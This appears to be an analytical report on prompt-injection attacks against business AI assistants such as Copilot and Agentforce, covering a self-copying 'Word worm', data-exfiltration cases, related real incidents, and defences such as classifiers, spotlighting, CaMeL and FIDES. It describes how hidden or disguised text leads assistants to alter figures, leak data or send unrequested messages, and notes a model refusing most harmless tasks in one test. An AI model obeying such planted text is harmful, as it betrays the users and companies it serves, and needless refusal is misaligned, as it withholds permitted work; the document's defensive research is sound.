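News reports called the finding a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. Classic worms spread without help, but this one spreads only as fast as people reuse each other's documents. How far it spreads depends on how many new affected documents each affected document produces on average. If the average is one half, the original leads to about one more affected document in total before the spread stops. If it is two, the next three rounds add two, four and eight. Nobody has published a measurement from a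 real company, but a quarterly report that staff always base on the previous one would at least keep the spread going.

Måløy calls it one of the first public demonstrations of this kind of spread through documents in a mainstream office product, and credits an earlier research worm, Morris II, which spread between email assistants. Willison (2026) writes in *AI Worming through Word* that he had often seen hidden white text, for example in job applications, but never before with instructions to copy itself.

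### Two fixes in 144 days

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026, and Microsoft confirmed it on 31 March. The first fix came on 3 April with a new version of Copilot's editing feature. It blocked the original wording of the attack, but by 9 April Måløy had found another that worked. On 14 July Microsoft moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, GPT-5.5. A day later Måløy reproduced the attack, including the copying, with the even newer GPT-5.6.

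Måløy extended the usual 90-day deadline twice. The second extension, of two weeks, came after the July fix failed. When he published, 144 days after the first report, the attack still worked with all of Microsoft's fixes in place. He withheld the exact wording but described the method, arguing that companies could not protect themselves against a risk they did not know about. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 30 million.

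Microsoft told The Register that it had "addressed the findings reported by the researcher" and that it uses several layers of protection, which it keeps strengthening. The statement is compatible with Måløy's account if "the findings" means the particular wordings he had sent in. Microsoft gave no date for a fix that would stop new wordings.

Måløy doubts that a filter can solve the problem, because a model has to read a text to judge whether it is hostile, and the text can influence that judgement. A separate filter in front of the model would face the same difficulty, since it would need to be about as capable as the model to recognise a well-disguised instruction.

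That argument is about text in general, and hidden text is an easier case. Ordinary program code could remove white-on-white passages before the model reads them, or warn the user when Copilot writes one. An attacker could still put the instructions in plain view on page 40 of a long analysis, but a careful reader would then have a chance to find them.

For now, Måløy advises employees to treat outside documents as untrusted, review them before using them with Copilot, and check the result before sharing it. He also suggests that Copilot attach a record to each document it writes, listing the sources and the model's changes. A company that discovered one altered report could use these records to find the others, though they would not prevent an infection.

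## What harm has been recorded so far?

The Word attack halved figures only in Måløy's own test documents. Most of the other attacks described so far also took place only in tests, and nobody has reported a victim. The confirmed harm had other causes.

| Who caused it | Cases described so far | Known victims | What part an assistant played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals or states | 2: the Salesloft Drift theft, and campaigns by false IT staff in Teams (counted as one) | Hundreds of companies in the Drift theft; an unknown number in Teams | Thieves used the access that a chat assistant held; none in the Teams campaigns |
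| Nobody on purpose | 1: Copilot's summaries of confidential mail | An unknown number of organisations | Copilot read mail that its customers had told it to leave alone |
| Researchers | About 25, from EchoLeak to the Word worm | None | In most of them, a model followed an attacker's text |

The figure of 25 depends on what counts as a case. It treats the three ReLeak attacks as one case and includes a few flaws, such as the one in Microsoft's *Agent ID Administrator* role, that did not involve an assistant's answers. The "Summarize with AI" buttons, which were meant to plant preferences in assistants' memories, fit none of the groups because businesses used them on real people but nobody has measured the effect.

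### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift, made by the sales software company Salesloft, is a chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to their Salesforce records. For each connection, Drift held an OAuth token, a common kind of access token that works for anyone who has it, including someone who stole it.

The theft began with Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, an intruder had access to the account between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user, and later got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and the customers' tokens were stored. In September, CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder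 got into either the GitHub account or the Amazon cloud.

From 8 August to at least 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from one customer's Salesforce system after another. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the stolen records included customer accounts, possible deals, user details and support cases. They think the intruder mainly wanted credentials, because the intruder later searched the data for passwords and keys to other cloud services. On 9 August the intruder also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts that companies had connected to Drift.

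Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*). One stolen token had been enough to obtain the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift, and a program then automated the copying. Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers"; 700 may well be a small share of its customers, but it is still a lot of companies. By September, 22 companies had publicly confirmed that the theft affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025).

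One of them was the internet company Cloudflare, which used Drift to let website visitors contact it. Cloudflare (2025) published an unusually detailed account. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on 12 August, and on 14 August spent several hours studying how the support team worked. On 17 August the thief copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job. Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs.

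The thief took mostly contact details and ordinary support correspondence from Cloudflare. But customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into support requests, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. As of late August, Mandiant had not seen further use of the stolen credentials in its investigations either.

Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens on 20 August, and according to Google the attacks then stopped.

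The thief used the stolen tokens to get into Salesforce directly and did not need to trick Drift's chatbot, so no prompt injection was involved. Tokens from a survey tool or a shared calendar with the same kind of access would have worked just as well. CyberScoop's headline linked the thefts to a "third-party AI agent", which describes the product correctly but could easily mislead readers about the method.

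The case still matters for anyone connecting an assistant to company records, because the connection needs credentials that someone has to store. Drift's maker stored the credentials of hundreds of companies, so one intrusion was enough to expose them all. BodySnatcher involved a similar weakness, since ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer.

### Copilot and the confidential mail

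In January 2026 customers noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot was summarising emails it was supposed to ignore. Companies can attach a label such as "Confidential" to an email and set a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps anything with that label away from Copilot. For some weeks such policies failed for mail in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft blamed a code error, according to Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards*.

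Nobody outside Microsoft can say exactly how long the fault lasted. Customers first reported it on 21 January. *Microsoft says bug causes Copilot to summarize confidential emails* dates the start of the repair to early February, and Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the fault on 18 February and said a worldwide fix was in place. The fault therefore lasted between two and four weeks after the first report, plus however long it went unnoticed. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* is by the administrator of an affected tenant, who missed the problem at first.

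Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they were not already entitled to see. This is plausible, because people can normally open their own sent mail and drafts. Intelligibberish objects that this defence misses the purpose of the labels, and the objection seems right. A company keeps a labelled email away from Copilot because Copilot might repeat the contents in a summary, which the email's author might then paste into a report for other people.

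The fault was therefore a failure of a safeguard, and no evidence has emerged that it gave data to an outsider. It would have made an injection more damaging, though, because a hostile email that reached Copilot during those weeks could probably have led the model to draw on the labelled mail. Setting up the policy correctly would not have protected a customer, because the error was in Microsoft's code.

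### False IT staff in Teams

Criminals have often used Teams in attacks that don't involve its AI assistants. In April 2026, Microsoft described a typical intrusion. Someone in another tenant starts a chat with an employee and claims to be from the IT department, perhaps offering help with a security update or a spam filter. Sometimes the impostor calls as well. The impostor then persuades the employee to start Quick Assist, a Windows program for remote help, and approve the connection.

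The impostor now controls the employee's computer. In the intrusions Microsoft observed, the attackers installed their own software, moved to more important machines in the company's network and copied business documents to outside cloud storage.

States use the method too. Unit 42's *When “Hi, This Is IT” Comes Through Microsoft Teams* reports that Cloaked Ursa, which the American and British governments link to Russian foreign intelligence, used hijacked accounts to send Teams messages with links to fake Microsoft login pages. In December 2025, another group, which Mandiant calls UNC6692, posed as helpdesk staff.

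These attacks seem to be growing. Collaboration tools accounted for 42% of the phishing alerts in Unit 42's security product in the first four months of 2026, up from 30% in the previous four months. This share covers only one firm's customers and could also have risen because email phishing fell, and it does not count successful attacks. But in guidance last updated in September 2026, Rapid7, another security firm, also reported an increase.

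Unit 42's explanation is that years of training have made employees wary of email, but they are much less wary of chat. Microsoft stresses that Teams labels outside senders, asks the employee to accept or block them, and shows further warnings if a message looks like phishing. Because the attackers succeed by persuading people to ignore these safeguards, Microsoft sees no weakness in Teams itself. Rapid7 is more critical and compares a Teams installation that lets any outsider write to staff to a mail server with no filter. Both descriptions are accurate, but Rapid7's is more useful to administrators, who can restrict outside chats to known organisations but can do little to stop a tired employee from ignoring a warning.

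The campaigns are good evidence that employees trust what appears in a work chat, even when a label marks the sender as an outsider. They are not evidence about assistants, because the impostor persuades a person and no model reads the message or acts on it. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that the attackers used Copilot, even after they took over a computer that might have given them access to it.

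The same misplaced trust could make an attack through an assistant worse. In Zenity's SalesBleed test, text from a web form made Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack. Such messages come from a tool the company installed, so employees would have even less reason to doubt them than a chat from a stranger.

### Have criminals used prompt injection against company assistants?

No confirmed case seems to have become public between September and early December 2026. The newest disclosure from that period, ReLeak, came from researchers who knew of no real attacks. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for injecting instructions into AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but it does not show that anyone has used such tools to steal from a company.

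One likely reason for the gap is that criminals have had easier methods. An attack like ReLeak needs a carefully written email, and it works only when an employee asks Copilot the right question. It obtains only what that question brings up, and it stops working when Microsoft closes the route the data leaves by. By contrast, the Drift tokens let thieves retrieve hundreds of companies' records with ordinary database queries. Starting Quick Assist often takes less than a minute once an employee has agreed to let the fake technician in.

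This could change fairly quickly if criminals use AI agents, as Cato did, to look for new ways to get data out, and companies connect their assistants to more data.

### How far can the record be trusted?

Most of the researchers' findings come from firms that sell protection against the problems they found. This gives the firms a reason to choose alarming names, publish the worst version of an attack and describe a demonstration as though every customer were in danger. Their commercial interest is a weaker reason to doubt that the flaws existed, because Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow repaired most of them and would have had no reason to repair flaws that weren't real. Måløy, who reached similar results with Copilot, is a data scientist, not a security vendor.

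The firms' commercial interest probably distorts their choice of what to study more than their results. Copilot accounts for about half of the researchers' cases, which may reflect its fame as much as its safety. A less famous assistant may have no published flaws only because no one has looked for them.

Severity scores don't show which attacks have caused harm. ForcedLeak, EchoLeak and BodySnatcher all received scores above 9, but none has a known victim. The Drift theft harmed hundreds of companies through stolen tokens, and Salesforce and Google both said that it did not result from a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. A manager who ranked threats by score alone could easily overlook the theft.

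News reports blur the difference between researchers' tests and real attacks. The headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although ReLeak was Cato's research. The headline of *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) describes the researchers behind SearchLeak as attackers, while the article's summary calls them security researchers. The number of articles is also poor evidence of harm, since many repeat one another. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) states that it was checked against only one source, another news site's report.

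The same error can get into databases used to count incidents. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* covers ShareLeak and PipeLeak, the two attacks that Capsule Security demonstrated through public forms. It classes them as an incident with actual harm, on the grounds that someone had exploited the flaws "in practice (not just theoretical)". The only known exploitation was Capsule's own demonstration. The entry discloses that an AI system wrote the assessment. Anyone who adds up such entries will overestimate the harm that has occurred.

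The record may also understate the harm. A finding of "no evidence of exploitation" depends on how well the software maker searched, and makers rarely explain how they did so. Logs may also fail to show an attack, as Costello pointed out about BodySnatcher. Even Cloudflare, a security company, began responding to the Drift theft only when Salesforce and Salesloft alerted it six days later, although the thief had made plainly abnormal queries from outside Cloudflare's network. An assistant that follows a hostile email can be harder to detect, because it looks up files for an employee who is entitled to them, just as it does in normal use.

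Victims who find out often don't say so publicly. By September 2025, 22 companies had disclosed that the Drift theft affected them. That was about 3% of the 700 that Google considered potentially affected, though some of the others may have lost nothing. The public learned the scale of the theft mainly because Google could count the organisations from outside. Nobody could make such a count if a hundred companies each suffered a separate injection.

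Cases in which no data leaves the company would be the hardest to detect. If a buyer paid the false price increase in the supplier's email, the auditors would probably attribute it to carelessness.

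## Which technical defences work, and how well?

The supplier's email with the false price increase has to pass several technical defences before it leads to a payment, and an auditor who finds the increase a year later is too late to stop that payment. Labels and filters come first, then the model's training, and finally restrictions on what the assistant may do with its answer. Much of the best evidence on the early stages comes from one public contest.

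### LLMail-Inject, a contest on a simulated email assistant

Microsoft and several academic partners built an email assistant and invited the public to attack it. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts between December 2024 and April 2025. Each attempt was an email. A simulated employee then asked the assistant a fixed question, such as a request to summarise recent mail. The attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defences failed to detect it, and the model sent an unrequested message with the required content to the required address. Participants knew which defences they faced, and there was no penalty for failed attempts.

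In the main phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 attempts succeeded. The share of teams that eventually succeeded is a better measure of the risk from a determined attacker, because many of the failed attempts were drafts of an email that later worked.

| Defence | Teams that eventually broke it | Average attempts before a team's first success | Working attacks caught in a later replay |
|---|---|---|---|
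| Prompt Shield, Microsoft's commercial text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker, which looks for a change of task in a model's internal activity | 44% | 159 | 76–95% |
| A second language model acting as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% |
| All of them together | 17% | – | 99.8% (the three detectors) |

The first column covers GPT-4o-mini in a scenario where the attacker had to extract a profit forecast from another email. The second column shows averages across teams whose results differed greatly.

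The organisers strengthened nearly everything for a second phase, and nobody broke the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini. They changed so much at once that they cannot tell which change helped. The attacks had also improved, and Prompt Shield caught only 42–49% of the successful ones from that phase.

The contest also showed why attackers find it hard to meet every condition at once. About 19% of the emails that the defences flagged had made the model send a message, compared with 4% of those they missed. Disguising an instruction well enough to get it past a filter seems to make the model less likely to act on it.

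### Marking outside text as data

Spotlighting puts the emails between markers with a random ending that an outsider cannot guess. It also replaces the spaces in the emails with a short random string, so every word from outside looks different from the user's words. The system prompt then tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way.

More than half the teams in the contest still got past spotlighting. This fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that a text's style can outweigh its label. How much spotlighting reduces an assistant's usefulness depends on the model. With Phi-3, the weaker of the contest's two models, spotlighting stopped almost every attack in the scenarios with many emails, but Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model could not process the unusual formatting. If so, the assistant would also be of little use for legitimate email.

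Products commonly use some kind of label already. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard set of tags, and signatures that show where a text came from and whether anyone has altered it. Its contributors work at companies including Google, Meta and Salesforce. A signature would expose a forged email, but not a hostile passage in a genuine email from the supplier's sales representative.

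### Classifiers

A classifier scores each text and blocks any that score above a threshold. Microsoft sells one, Prompt Shields, to companies that build their own agents, and recommends running it on both tool descriptions and what the tools return. Copilot has a classifier of its own, which missed the emails in both EchoLeak and ReLeak.

A classifier's threshold determines how many harmless emails it flags. The contest's organisers set the thresholds so that each classifier would flag fewer than 5% of the harmless emails in their test set. At a company that receives 10,000 harmless emails a day, a 5% error rate would keep 500 of them from the assistant.

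Lowering a classifier's threshold does not help if its scores are uninformative. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, while the other made an ordinary request. Two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard scored the email claiming authority above the ordinary request in 43% and 59% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

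This is a harsh test, because neither email contains anything like a classic injection, and whether the claim is false depends on what the user authorised. But a deployed classifier that reads only incoming mail cannot see what the user authorised either.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) suggests that filters with equal security can differ greatly in usefulness. Without a defence, 17.5% of its attacks succeeded. A small classifier and a research filter called PromptArmor (which shares its name with the security firm) each reduced this to 7.5%, but the assistant completed 40% of its tasks with the classifier and 90% with PromptArmor. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 attacks, so a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance. The gap in completed tasks is less likely to be.

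### What a 99% filter is worth

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent of the others, it has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of stopping all of 300 attempts. The attacker therefore has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. An even chance takes only 69 attempts, and an attacker can easily send that many emails.

Real attempts are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. Many are near-copies of each other. If a filter recognises an email, 300 copies of it amount to one failed attempt. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of successful attacks may likewise be one attack repeated many times.

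Some targets resist almost every attack, while others fail quickly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of ten would succeed in 38% of cases, and at least one of a hundred in 99%. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%.

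The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it treats attempts as independent and attackers learn from their failures. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model attack an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and revise its email after each failure, with up to 45 emails for each of 150 scenarios. The unrevised emails had worked in 0.67% of cases. At that rate, 45 independent attempts would succeed about 26% of the time, but the learning attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. An attacker who finds one working email can also send it to every other company with the same assistant until the maker fixes it. The formula gives good reason to distrust a claim such as "stops 99% of attacks", but it is a poor way to predict the chance of a break-in.

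### Models trained to resist

Developers can train the model itself to prioritise the system prompt and the user over text that a tool fetches. OpenAI calls this an instruction hierarchy. SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model, was trained on examples of injections to resist them.

SecAlign let through fewer than 5% of attacks in earlier tests. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest, 32% worked on SecAlign, 58% on GPT-4o and 23% on GPT-5. But when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave SecAlign 4,300 emails from the same contest and told it to summarise them and report anything suspicious, it sent no forbidden messages. The 32% and 0% results come from the same model and the same collection of attacks, so a model's robustness figure depends heavily on the task and the instructions around it.

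The training had side effects. SecAlign reported 55% of those injections to the user, while the ordinary Llama model reported 90%. When the user asked only for a summary of the paired business emails, SecAlign sent an unrequested reply to 88% of those that claimed authority, compared with 54% for the ordinary model. Zorz also describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

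Newer models do resist better, at least in their makers' tests:

- Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards, as VentureBeat reports from the system card, the document that accompanies a model's release.
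- Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.
- OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, by OpenAI's figures of October 2026 in Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. About one in 35 therefore worked.

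No attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%. The companies' figures are also hard to compare. For models from the first half of 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic had published injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI a single score on known attacks, and Google nothing specific to injection. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models score too well on the common tests for the results to reveal much, so it trained a model to attack its other models and find weaknesses to fix.

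Independent testers still get past the defences. Gray Swan ran a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and an attack counted only if the agent also hid it from the user. Every model failed at times, from 0.5% of attempts for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The security firm PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, in *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office tasks. Reco, another security vendor, planted an instruction in a lead record in a Salesforce Agentforce test, and Anthropic's Fable 5 followed it and looked up an unrelated company's deals. This is a single example from a firm with a commercial interest, but it repeats the lead-form attack from ForcedLeak on a much newer model.

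Customers get this defence automatically whenever the software maker switches models, but the new assistant may also refuse more harmless tasks. In a test reported in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect that it associated the well-known test environment with attacks, so the rate in an ordinary office may be much lower.

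### Limits on tools

The simplest way to limit what an injection can do is to give an agent only the tools its job requires. An assistant without a tool for sending email can't send one, whatever instructions an attacker injects. Microsoft advises Copilot Studio customers to switch off the "Allow all" setting for MCP connections and enable tools one by one. Willison has highlighted a set of design patterns based on the same principle, which prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks.

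A system can also choose which tools to make available for each request. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested such a filter on AgentDojo, a collection of 97 simulated tasks in an office suite, a bank, a travel agency and Slack. The model had to select the tools it needed before reading any outside text. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20. The filter cannot help when the user's task and the attack need the same tool. For example, an agent that has to email a summary to a manager must keep its email tool, which an attack can also use.

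Rules can also be finer, such as allowing an agent to pay only suppliers already on file. Progent, a research system, checks every tool call against such rules. *CapLite* (2026) compared several defences on 15 models and found that Progent left agents more useful than the other defences did, but let through 676 attacks. *INFUSE* (2026) tested only an adapted version of Progent, and found that it did not clearly reduce attacks and cut the agents' useful work by 64–75% on three of four models. How well such rules work seems to depend heavily on who writes them and for which tasks.

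### Human approval and allowlists

Agentforce, Copilot Studio and Copilot Cowork can all ask a person to confirm an action, although Cowork did not ask before sending messages to its own user. In Costello's work on ServiceNow, the second-order attacks succeeded only when tools ran without confirmation.

None of the contests and benchmarks described here measured the most important number, how often a real employee rejects a hostile action. Costa and colleagues share Meta's worry about blind approval and call the problem "confirmation fatigue". Every question interrupts employees, so a company that asks about every action interrupts them the most and may get the least attention in return. It makes more sense to ask only about rare, serious actions, such as a change of bank details.

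Allowlists for outgoing requests, which Copilot and Agentforce both use, burden users much less. They have no measured success rate to compare with those of the filters, only a history of failures and repairs. EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and SearchLeak each got data out through an allowed address.

Microsoft describes how this could also happen with a tool. In its example, a finance team connects its agent to an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. Someone at the service changes the tool's description, which the agent reads as instructions. The next time an analyst asks about a supplier, the agent adds a summary of thirty unpaid invoices to its request to the service. Nothing looks wrong, because the company approved the service and the analyst is allowed to see the invoices. Microsoft recommends reviewing changed descriptions as carefully as changed system prompts, and inspecting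 the data in outgoing requests as well as their destination.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

The defences described so far either assess the text or restrict the assistant regardless of what it has read. Microsoft's FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, records where each piece of data came from and uses that record to determine what the assistant may do next.

Every item has two labels. One records whether the item's source is trusted, and the other can list who may read the item. When the system combines two items, only people on both lists may read the result (the calculation that left Ana, Ben and Carla with 25 files in common). Ordinary program code checks the labels before each action. For example, a rule might forbid payments once the model that plans the work has read anything untrusted.

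With only these rules, one email from a supplier would block most useful work for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text from the planning model. Suppose the buyer asks for a summary of the supplier's three latest emails, to go to the buyer's manager:

1. The planning model calls the tool that fetches the emails. It receives a placeholder, and the text stays in storage.
2. It asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever is behind the placeholder. The summary goes into storage too.
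3. It sends the stored summary to the manager without having read it.

If a passage tells the assistant to write to someone else, only the second model reads it, and that model can't send anything. Sometimes the plan depends on the text, as when the buyer wants a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. The second model is then allowed to answer only yes or no, so an attacker can still cause a wrong answer but can't pass on an instruction.

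On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the rules stopped every genuine attack, with or without the hiding. Hiding alone let 21 attacks through. The guarantee comes from the rules, but they make the assistant less useful, and hiding restores some of that usefulness.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, but the comparison is with a planner under the same rules, not with the unprotected agent. Averaged over the four environments, the unprotected agent completed 84% of its tasks, the basic planner with rules 42%, and FIDES with rules 50%. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, handled the placeholders much better. When FIDES used o1 and the rules were switched off, it performed only 6.3% worse than the basic planner.

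The test setup favoured FIDES because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly those fields that AgentDojo's attacks use, which guaranteed that the labels were correct. A company would have to label its own mail, files and customer records, and a sales lead record that mixes a salesperson's notes with a stranger's text would need a separate label for each field.

FIDES also does not guarantee that a summary is accurate. The supplier's email can still make the second model report a price increase that nobody agreed to. Microsoft has published the code with a tutorial, but there seems to be no public evidence that Microsoft 365 Copilot uses FIDES.

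### CaMeL: write the plan first

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, has the planning model write a short program from the user's request before the system reads any outside text. The program fixes which tools may run and in what order. A second model, which has no access to tools, reads the emails and documents, and the software that runs the program tracks where each value came from. Outside text can influence which of the planned branches the program takes, but it can't add a new one.

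Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on five models, with 949 attacks on each, using AgentDojo tasks divided among several cooperating agents. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. CaMeL could not lower the rate for GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without it, though the researchers caution that stronger attacks might have succeeded.

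All the remaining successes happened where one agent passed work to another. The first agent put a stranger's text into its request, and the second treated the whole request as its user's instruction. The researchers' repair sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, after which no attack worked. The lesson applies to Joule and Copilot passing questions to each other, since two well-protected assistants can still form an unprotected pair. (One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, also helped create CaMeL.)

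On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. CaMeL has to plan before it sees the data, so it handles requests like "send this file to Ben" better than "deal with whatever is in this email". *CapLite* also found that CaMeL used over three times as many tokens per task as an undefended agent, and let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) put the cost of 17 tasks that involved operating a computer at $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES.

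Some tests are less favourable. In *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. *INFUSE*, which again tested its own adaptation of CaMeL, found no clear benefit from it.

Most of these tests used fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. However, hundreds of people attacked Spotlighting and Prompt Shield, adjusting their emails after each failure. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a preliminary study, tried adaptive attacks on Progent but left CaMeL for future work. CaMeL's near-zero rates have therefore been tested less thoroughly than its design merits. None of the business assistants described here is publicly known to use CaMeL or FIDES.

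### Can anyone solve prompt injection?

Abdelnabi, who also helped organise the contest, and Bagdasarian argue that the usual remedy, separating instructions from data, wrongly assumes that outside text should never affect what an agent does. Office work depends on agents responding to some of that text. Their example is an emailed request for a travel refund which states that the head of department has approved it. The agent ought to act if the approval is real, but an attacker who invented the approval could send an identical email.

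The proof considers an honest request and an attack that look the same to the agent after all the checks it can make. The agent should act on the first but not the second, yet it must act with the same probability, *p*, in both cases. It therefore falls for the attack with probability *p* and refuses the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates always add up to 1, so better training can change *p* but can't reduce the sum.

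The proof's weak point is its condition that the two situations still look the same to the agent "after all the checks it can make". If the agent can look up the approval in the refund system, it can tell them apart and the proof does not apply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit. They do not prove that such twin situations exist in every deployment, but they expect them to become more common as agents gain autonomy.

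One experiment suggests that explicit instructions can help. Agents received emails that asked them to do a permitted internal task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Both rates fell to zero when the user's instructions stated that outside messages needed approval. The rate for the older GPT-5.2 fell from 65% to 12%.

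Microsoft argues for layered defence because any single control can fail. Its approach places controls at several points, from approving tools and screening text to checking outgoing data and searching the logs afterwards, so that an attack has to pass them all. LLMail-Inject supports this, since the combined defences stopped far more teams than any single defence did. However, the layers' failures overlap somewhat. If the contest's first classifier and the newest version of TaskTracker had erred independently, together they would have missed about 4.7% of the working attacks, but they missed 7.6%. A company that multiplies its suppliers' failure rates will therefore underestimate how many attacks get through.

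The two positions conflict less than the title of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's paper suggests. Many layers of defence work without determining whether a claim in an email is true. Copilot has almost no legitimate reason to load an image from a stranger's server with company data in the address, so blocking the image disrupts little legitimate work and stops that theft whatever the email says. Layers can do a great deal against EchoLeak and similar attacks, to which the proof is largely irrelevant.

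Attacks that look like ordinary business are harder to block without also blocking legitimate work. For example, a message that appears to come from a supplier may say that its bank account has changed and that the head of purchasing knows about it. Filters have nothing to catch, and the payment system is already an approved destination. FIDES would block the change, but it would also block a genuine one. In AgentDojo's banking tests, where many tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, task completion fell from 98.8% without protection to 52.5% with FIDES. Costa and colleagues note that most of the failures they examined were intended effects of the defence.

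The remaining defence is to check claims against something the sender does not control, such as the company's own records or a person who knows. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also recommend this, with a model that judges the context and a separate layer that verifies claims. This is also a layered defence, and it works only as far as the company has records to check against.

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the figures since then are better but still consistent with that. Willison (2026) says the new training makes attacks much harder, but still advises against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

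## How can an organisation assess its own deployment?

A company can list everyone who can write text that its assistant reads, and every way the assistant could send data out, even though it cannot be sure that its suppliers' emails contain no hidden instructions.

The water pump manufacturer in this example and its purchasing assistant are fictional, but the settings discussed below are real. The assistant appears in a panel in the company's business software and in Teams, where it answers each employee in a private chat. It can look up orders, invoices and contracts, prepare new orders and send email.

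### Counting the paths

Four kinds of text reach the assistant: questions from staff, emails from suppliers, notes that suppliers add to their invoices, and messages in the purchasing team's channels, some of them from guests. Outsiders can write the last three. They could also put words into an employee's question through a prefilled link or a hostile browser extension, but these routes are not counted here because the employee would first have to click the link or install the extension.

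Data can leave in three ways. The assistant can display an image from an outside server, write a link that Teams fetches for a preview, or send an email.

An attacker needs one input and one exit. Any input can work with any exit, so three inputs and three exits make nine possible paths. In one of them, a supplier's note on an invoice makes the assistant put a rival supplier's prices into the address of an image.

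It makes sense to start with the exits. Closing one exit removes as many paths as removing one input, namely three. The company bought the assistant to read supplier emails and invoices, but few people in purchasing need it to show pictures from strangers' servers.

New features multiply the paths in the same way. If the assistant could also save files, and other software followed the links in them, as in ReLeak, there would be twelve paths. Answering in the channel instead of privately would add another exit, because any guest there could read the answers.

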